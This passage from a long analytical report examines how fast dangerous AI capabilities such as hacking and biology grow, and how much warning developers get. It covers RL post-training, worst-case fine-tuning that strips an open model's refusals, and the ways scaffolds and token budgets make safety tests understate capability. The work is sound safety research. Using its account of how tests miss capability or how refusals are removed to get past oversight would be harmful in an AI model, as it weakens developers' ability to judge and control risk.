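| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is consistent with Naam's result on both task length and slow growth. The exact match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, because the calculation extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. The 50% row needs much less extrapolation, and its doubling time is fairly close to METR's. OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

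One possible reason is that some failures have little to do with the model's skill. If 15% of tasks are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon can stay short for a long time while skill keeps rising. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this. He says uncertainty about its size does not change his conclusions much, but the right size is hard to know, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it.

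The average also covers very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to run finished models. The average could therefore change if researchers asked for a different mix of tasks, even if the model stayed the same.

METR addressed much of Naam's argument about the gap in documentation published before his post. Besides the difference between newcomers and people who know the project, METR notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when it is checked automatically. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam acknowledges that METR had warned of a gap of up to tenfold, but replies that factors of 33 and 41 are much larger. At 50% success the gap is probably smaller, about 16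 to 24 times if the usual difference between 50% and 80% horizons holds for the benchmark estimates. That is near the top of the range METR found between its contractors and maintainers.

Naam makes a strong case against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of reliable research. His case for slow growth is weaker, because it depends on the 80% success rate. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so it would close in 20 months if the horizon doubled every 4 months. If the doubling time were 19 months, it would take about eight years.

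His findings are also compatible with a large speed-up of research. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that fails half the time, because a failed attempt does little harm. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are opinions, and OpenAI still describes people as central to the work. But the answers fit what Anthropic's staff told METR, that unreliable assistance can speed up research long before a model can work alone.

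### What a faster pace does to warning time

In the earlier example, the model was three doublings from the dangerous level after allowing for under-elicitation. The doubling time was 4 months and the result arrived 4 months late, which left 8 months of warning. The table shows the same case with each estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
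| Unchanged | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 2.9 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 times (METR's best estimate) | 2 months | 2 months |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 1.3 months | None |

Halving the doubling time cuts the warning by three-quarters, because the detection delay stays at four months. A safeguard that takes six months to build is ready in time only if the pace has risen by less than a factor of 1.2. Ord's reading of 1.4 and METR's of 2 are both above that, so this safeguard would be late either way. A safeguard that takes four months would be ready in time at Ord's pace but two months late at METR's.

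METR's study measured one company's progress on a benchmark index, and dangerous skills may not speed up by the same factor. A doubling time calculated from 2026 models may also include part of the acceleration already. If so, dividing it by 2 counts that part twice. Half of the 3.6 months reported in November, 1.8 months, is therefore better treated as a fast case than as the central one. With three doublings left and a 4-month delay, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 6.8 months of warning, and a doubling time of 1.8 months gives 1.4.

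## How reinforcement learning raises capability during post-training

Much of the rise in a skill between one model release and the next can happen in a single run of reinforcement learning for reasoning, on an unchanged base model. A doubling time calculated from model releases doesn't show when the rise happened, and developers rarely publish scores from the middle of such runs. The most complete public record covers school mathematics, while the evidence for dangerous skills is mostly before-and-after comparisons.

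### One training step by hand

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described the training method for its R1 models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
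4. An update to the model's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)**

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the second is right. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. The update therefore moves the model strongly towards the right answer and less strongly away from each wrong one. If the model later gets three of the four right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73.

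If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all four are right. With the groups of 16 answers that DeepSeek used, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 81% of groups. That share falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 2% at 0.1%. Progress on a hard kind of problem therefore tends to start slowly, speed up once there are enough successes to learn from, and slow again when few failures are left.

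### From 15.6% to 77.9% in one run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, starting from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on example answers. Each step used 32 problems and 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This result is old and concerns a harmless skill, but it is useful because DeepSeek published the whole curve of scores during training.

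The rise is 2.9 in log-odds. Success rates on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose by 2.3 over two years of new models. The skills are too different to convert the rise into months, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a single run can add. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), only 3.75% of the computing used for pre-training. A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish the run in a little over four days.

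Some of the early gain probably came from learning to give usable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses. DeepSeek rewarded its model partly for putting the reasoning and the answer in the requested format. A low score at the start of a run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

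The curve also jumps at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an answer from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000. Both the score and the length of the answers rose sharply. Extending the curve from the first 8,000 steps would not have predicted this jump, because a change of setting caused it. Even before that, the model's reasoning had been getting steadily longer during training, so part of its improvement came from using more computation on each problem.

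### Hacking and biology scores from GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI's tests of its own models are the nearest public equivalent for dangerous skills. GPT-4o came out before the company's reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of those, o1, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. Its successor, o3, followed in April 2025 and was trained with more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME and o1 averaged 74%, with one attempt per problem.

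The table shows capture-the-flag results from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), *o1 system card* (2024) and *o3 and o4 mini system card*. A task counts as solved if any of the allowed attempts succeeds.

| Model | Attempts | High-school level | College level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
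| o3 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

Scores on professional tasks rose by similar amounts in log-odds from GPT-4o to o1 (2.7) and from o1 to o3 (2.3), although the second rise was much larger in percentage points (46, compared with 12). The 2.7 figure is rough because GPT-4o's score of 1% can rest on one or two tasks, but there is no good evidence that progress sped up between the two steps. The second step took only about four months, though, which is fast by the standard of AISI's apprentice-level tasks.

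The scores in the first row aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o had fewer attempts than o1, with up to 30 rounds of tool use in each instead of 60, and because OpenAI changed the set of tasks. The full version of o1 scored below its preview, which OpenAI attributed largely to the preview's better instruction-following. A tester who had seen only those two models might have concluded that the skill had levelled off, four months before it rose sharply.

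OpenAI attributes o3's improvement to better tool use and an ability to benefit from long attempts. Reinforcement learning may well have taught it both, but the base model, the data or something else may also have changed between the models. The evidence is consistent with reinforcement learning having a large effect on hacking skill, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement that training caused. Despite the improvement, o3 could not complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks unless it was given part of the solution code.

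Biology scores rose less. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 59% on 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, 18 points (0.7 in log-odds) above GPT-4o. When OpenAI asked models to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain how to fix it, o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 points but remained below the median expert. These scores may have gained less from the training because programs can't check the answers in much of practical biology. Even so, OpenAI, which had judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, wrote when it released o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do so.

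### Epoch's break in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, because they arrived at about the same time and the acceleration was mainly in mathematics and programming, which their training rewards.

But the break comes five months before o1-preview. An estimated break date can easily be off by a few months, so reasoning models could still have caused the speedup, but the dates alone can't show whether they did. Developers were also spending more on computing, data and staff in the same period, and an index built from public benchmarks can't separate these causes. The finding shows that progress sped up at about the time this training spread, but not how much of the speedup came from the training.

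If reinforcement learning did cause much of the acceleration, part of that acceleration may be temporary. Khatri and colleagues report a leap similar in size to o3's between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A developer that started from R1-Zero's 3.75% share and made two tenfold increases would be using nearly four times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. After that, the amount used for reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing power. This is a reason to expect a slowdown at some point, though METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months gives little sign that it had begun by then.

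### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest public case of a dangerous skill rising without a new release. The newer checkpoint that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first, and could also complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier AI can do.

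The difference on The Last Ones could be luck. Two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them in 10 attempts each would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement much more likely. If all the steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and independent, going from 3 to 6 completions means the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. That would slightly more than double the horizon, equivalent to nearly six months of progress at AISI's February rate. With so few attempts, the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

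AISI doesn't say what Anthropic changed, so reinforcement learning is only one possible explanation for the gain. The size of the gain matters more for warning time than its cause. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one could lose several months of warning time without noticing.

### Does this training create ability or make it reliable?

After reinforcement learning, a model might be able to do something new, or it might do regularly what the base model did only occasionally. Researchers usually distinguish the two by letting both models try each problem many times and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

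Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score kept rising while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

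A hypothetical test with two problems shows how reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score on one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. The base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, because the update favours a style of reasoning that suits the first problem. The average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only the first.

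Luck alone does not seem to explain the base model's success when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest questions in one set, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it got right. In programming, an answer has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. The base model also already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained model produced. Distillation, in which a model learns by copying a stronger one, did add new reasoning patterns.

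In the main reply, the 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that these runs are too short and that prolonged training does widen the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both sides. They trained two open models, with 14 and 12 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result matched what Yue and colleagues had reported, with better scores when the model had one attempt at each problem and worse scores when it had 1,024. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model hardly ever solved, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. Adding some programming problems to the training also reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

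Cheng and colleagues also sorted the base and trained models' answers to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

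A strategy's absence from 16 of the base model's answers doesn't prove it was new. A strategy that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to explain both wider and narrower coverage. On their account, training can appear to create an ability when it has only made a very rare success more frequent.

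Evidence from short runs on fairly small open models suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability reliable. It is much less clear whether this holds for frontier models, whose runs are longer and involve tools and many rounds of action. Yue and colleagues thought that these changes, among others, might produce new abilities. Greater reliability alone can make a skill dangerous, since an intruder on a live network can't try a thousand times without someone noticing.

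### Early warning from repeated attempts

If training mainly makes rare successes common, testers can look for those successes before training. If a run raised a dangerous skill by 2.9 in log-odds, as much as R1-Zero's mathematics improved, a task that the earlier model completes in 5% of attempts would rise to about 50%. Ten attempts with the earlier model would have a 60% chance of producing no successes, while sixty attempts would have a less than 5% chance. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs £65 per attempt. At that price, sixty attempts would cost £3,900, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

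Repeating a test many times works poorly for long attacks that a model either completes or doesn't. A model with an 80% chance of success at each step completes 32 in a row less than once in a thousand attempts, and a tester would need about 3,800 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. Testers can find out which steps the model still can't do in fewer attempts if they start some of them partway through the attack. Laboratory work is even harder to test this way, because a novice can't repeat an eight-week trial hundreds of times.

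A tester also learns more from a success than from a failure. On BoxNet, the trained model solved at least a sixth of the problems within 1,024 attempts where the base model had failed in all 1,024 of its own. Some of that is chance, but a tester who relied on the base model's failures would have ruled out problems that the model could solve after one training run of 200 steps. Repeated attempts can therefore give earlier warning of a capability, but if every attempt fails, a developer shouldn't treat that as proof that the next training run is safe.

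### Predicting the curve of a run

Another source of warning is the early part of the run itself. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether reinforcement learning follows a predictable curve. They fitted this one:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M / C)ᴮ]**

R is the score after using an amount of computing C, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Plotted against the logarithm of computing, the curve is S-shaped. For a hypothetical run that starts at 10% with a ceiling of 70%, an M of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, it gives these scores:

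| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 625 | 14% |
| 2,500 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 40,000 | 58% |
| 160,000 | 66% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores stayed close to the prediction. Scores for a larger model also followed a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. They had to leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fit unstable.

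The prediction holds only for one model, one set of problems and one training method. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer was enough to raise the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer that finds such an improvement between two runs can't use the first run's curve to predict the second.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as those in training. Dangerous skills are more often by-products of training on something else, and predictions for such skills are less reliable. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their runs and used them to predict scores up to step 350, which took nearly twice as much computing. Scores in mathematics, the subject of most of the training, followed the predictions well. Programming and planning scores differed more from the predictions,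 and scores on single benchmarks were less predictable than the average across all benchmarks.

They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on the same logarithmic scale, the pattern that Meta reported for its Muse Spark model in 2026. Over the first 200 steps, the two shapes were almost impossible to tell apart. After that, one run stayed closer to the line, while the other flattened like the S-shaped curve. So a developer partway through a run may not know whether a skill is about to level off or keep rising.

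Even a good prediction leaves a developer little time to act. On 1,000 chips, the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run lasts about two days. Frontier runs are longer, but a prediction made during a run still gives at most as much warning as the time left in it. In that time, a developer could stop the run and test the latest checkpoint, but couldn't build a safeguard that takes months.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

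Anyone with enough skill and money can continue training an open-weight model with reinforcement learning, and can choose a dangerous skill as the target. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used additional reinforcement learning first to stop the model refusing, then to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking.

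The model refused almost no requests and lost little general ability. Many of its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it rarely refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Overall, it was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level, and at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

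The model's hacking skill barely improved. Its gain on professional capture-the-flag tasks was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general skills of this kind, and Wallace and colleagues think this left little to gain. The same hacking practice could improve a less extensively trained model much more.

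They also let the model attempt each task repeatedly, and estimated from the trend that it would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. They thought that might be practical for a well-funded group looking for software flaws on its own machines, but not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing, but it also had reason to test thoroughly, since it could not recall the weights afterwards. The paper lists reasons the result might be too low, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. The result also covers only one model, from mid-2025. For an open-weight model, the under-elicitation factor has to cover everything outsiders could add by further training. Here, further training added a good deal in biology and almost nothing in hacking, so using one factor for both would have been wrong.

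## How tools, scaffolds and larger token budgets raise a finished model's capability

A model can become more capable after its training has ended and its parameters no longer change. Someone may give it new tools, put it in a better scaffold, let it make many attempts and keep the best one, or let it work longer on each task. None of this requires the computing cluster that trained the model, and much of it happens after the developer has finished safety testing. The under-elicitation factor in the warning-time formula allows for ability that a test did not bring out.

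### Getting more from the same model

Tools make up for what a model does badly by itself. A model that makes mistakes in arithmetic can use a calculator, and one with a command line can test the attack program it has written by running it.

The scaffold determines what information the model receives and when it acts. In ReAct, a very simple design, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. Memory matters more as tasks get longer, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the task record with a summary that the model writes.

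Repeated attempts help only if someone or something can recognise a good one. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts include at least one success 89% of the time. A user with a reliable check can find that success, but one who chooses an attempt at random still has only a 20% chance of getting a good one. A hacker usually learns at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone growing cells may wait days to find out.

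Working longer gives a model time to find and fix its own mistakes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank at the largest budgets. Beyond a certain length, which varied by system and task, spending tokens on a new attempt worked better than continuing the old one.

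### Measuring an improvement in training compute

A calculator and a better scaffold improve different skills, so their effects are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

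1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.

**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C**

Davidson and colleagues take one example from a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to rate whether a solution was correct, selected the highest-rated one. This pair outscored a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned to give correct answers. Both sizes of model had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger one had used 26 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore more than 26.

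Fine-tuning the judge took 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution. The total was about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion. Most of the extra compute is used later, because writing and rating 100 solutions for each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
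|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some mathematics tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Judge choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | About 200 times |

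Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The researchers had little confidence in any single estimate, because they ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors may have chosen benchmarks on which their methods did well. A gain can also be large simply because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment.

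Even with these reservations, some safety margins look thin given these numbers. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If someone discovered an enhancement after the test that improved a dangerous skill as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would, the increase would be more than four times the margin.

Developers have built some of these gains into their models, so outsiders can no longer add them. Reasoning models, for instance, already work step by step, and prompting them to do so should help much less than it did in 2023. Newer research has focused on how much a model gains from more working time, which matters more for agents than it did for the question-answering models of 2021.

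### What a 2.5-million-token limit hides

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI tested the same models on the same cyber tasks with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The higher limit raised the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had limited runs on that range to 2.5 million tokens instead of 100 million, it would have recorded no completions and missed the arrival of models that can carry out the whole attack. AISI has not published a horizon for the ranges, so the best measured gain is the one on short tasks.

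A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. With 2.5 million tokens, an agent can make a full attempt at a short task but may run out partway through one that takes an expert several hours. The longer tasks are also more like a real attack.

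The extra tokens are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Testing is expensive because a tester has to repeat many tasks several times, while an attacker may need only one success.

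A larger token budget helps with some skills more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) combined larger budgets, compaction and repeated submissions on seven benchmarks. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work. On a set of hard medical questions, however, AISI says every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Advice on laboratory technique is probably closer to the medical questions than to hacking, so gains in cybersecurity are a poor guide to gains in biology.

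In one of McFadyen and colleagues' set-ups, the model could submit up to 999 answers and was told whether each was correct. This is fairly realistic for an attack on software, which either works or doesn't, but much less realistic for research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest public difference between two scaffolds is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a harmless skill, solving puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same day in September 2026.

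The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long records. The two headline scores used different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both harnesses use the maximum setting, with 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model didn't have to work out the same conclusions again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to none.

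OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and it also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the company's explanation.

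Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. Anyone who estimates the pace of progress by comparing scores from different harnesses attributes to the new model a large gain that came from the software around it.

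### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

If better models can manage with simple scaffolds, the gap between tested and real capability should close without any effort from testers. Some evidence from software work supports this. On SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, AISI compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. The agents' advantage peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and by late 2025 the two were converging. AISI could not tell whether the trend would last. The benchmark may have been close to saturation, or the scaffold builders may have needed more time to adapt to the newest models.

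METR reported a similar result in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, did not seem to give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's default scaffolds did. The newest models can also build part of a scaffold themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote its own planners and search programs for each game. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, deal with guards and predict patrols.

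The evidence from hacking exercises is less reassuring. In work published in 2025, AISI spent two weeks improving its cyber agent's prompts, tools and structure without changing the model. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

Scaffolds designed for a particular kind of task may still have an advantage. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds made for one benchmark can beat a general-purpose one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was promoting its own product, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but an improvement of that size would fit what happened with Astra.

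Token budgets matter more for newer models. According to AISI, many models before November 2025 soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost. Later models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as those in typical tests. McFadyen and colleagues held the scaffold and budgets fixed across three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. With large budgets, the newer generations usually solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably.

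The gap therefore seems to be closing for elaborate programming scaffolds but not for the time a model is given to work. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, the upward trend in cyber capability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so testers who keep the lower limit will miss more of that capability with each generation.

### How to estimate the under-elicitation factor

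Estimating the under-elicitation factor takes two horizons for the same model, on the same tasks and at the same success rate. One comes from the developer's test, and the other from the strongest set-up that an attacker could realistically afford:

**U = h(strong) / h(test)**

The warning lost, in months, is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(U). In AISI's case, U is 14 hours divided by 2 hours, or 7, which is 2.8 doublings. At the February rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the test result is about 13 months behind what the model can do.

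When results are given only as percentage scores, the log-odds conversion from the cyber section still gives a rough factor if the tasks are of similar length. Suppose AISI's better scaffold raised the success rate from 25% to 35%, a rise of 0.48 in log-odds. With a β of 0.86, as in the earlier examples, U is about 1.75. Two weeks of work on the scaffold would then have brought out nearly four months' worth of progress. The starting score and the slope β are both assumptions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be converted this way, because they measure how efficiently a model plays, not whether it can finish tasks of a known length.

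| Doubling time | Warning lost if U is 1.75 | Warning lost if U is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 10.1 months |
| 4.7 months | 3.8 months | 13.2 months |
| 8 months | 6.5 months | 22.5 months |

The same factor of improvement from better elicitation equals more months of progress when progress is slow, because new models would have taken longer to reach that level. A weak test is therefore a greater risk for a developer that feels safe because it expects slow progress.

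AISI's factor of 7 is uncertain because a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in its suite. It also should not be multiplied by 1.75 to allow for a better scaffold. AISI's better scaffold reached the same score with far fewer tokens, which suggests that the gains from a good scaffold and a large budget partly overlap. Testing the best scaffold and the large budget together is safer.

The factor U also changes over time. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles every 4.7 months and the trend at 50 million tokens is 60% steeper, then the horizon at 50 million doubles about every 2.9 months and U doubles roughly every eight months.

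Suppose that a cyber skill becomes dangerous when a well-equipped attacker's model has an 80% horizon of 56 hours. An analyst who starts from the 2-hour result and the 4.7-month doubling time will expect the danger in nearly 23 months. Including a U of 7 leaves two doublings, or 9.4 months. Using the steeper trend as well leaves just under 6 months of warning, minus any delay in detection.

The right value of U depends on whom the developer is worried about. A criminal with a few hundred dollars can afford several 50-million-token runs, while a government could pay for thousands of much longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a wide range of budgets to show both what people with few resources can do and what a well-funded group might achieve.

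### Why a judgement made at release can go out of date

A developer may test a model with the best tools and a large budget and still find a year later that its conclusion no longer holds. Other people will have built better scaffolds by then. Tokens may also have become cheaper, which lets an attacker with the same money run the model for longer. In AISI's cyber tests, using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. If that relationship continued at larger budgets, a tenfold fall in price would make the horizon about 4.5 times as long for the same spending, or more than two doublings. The gain would probably be smaller, because *When Agents Slow Down* reports falling returns, but no one would have to change the model to get it.

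Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any test result as a lower bound and keeping a safety margin, for instance by making thresholds easier to meet. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. Rules that apply only to large training runs offer little protection against these enhancements, because most of them use too little compute to be covered.

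A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, test new scaffolds as they appear, and restrict access if its earlier judgement of the model no longer holds. With an open-weight model, the developer can't do any of this or, as AISI notes, patch weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. The decision to publish the weights therefore has to allow for every new tool, scaffold and fall in price over the years that people will use the model.

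Closed models' lead over open-weight models can also be smaller than it looks. In AISI's cyber tests, a recent model with a budget of 50 million tokens had a time horizon of about 4 hours, twice that of the frontier when limited to 2.5 million. Someone willing to spend more on each task could get an open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier to outperform the best closed model's result on a test with a limited token budget.

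## How well rises are forecast and how often to test

A developer that knows how far its tests understate a model still has to decide when to test again. Testing every six months may be enough if skills rise steadily and someone can predict roughly by how much. It is much riskier if a skill can appear without warning, as some early research on large models seemed to show.

### Whether sudden jumps are real

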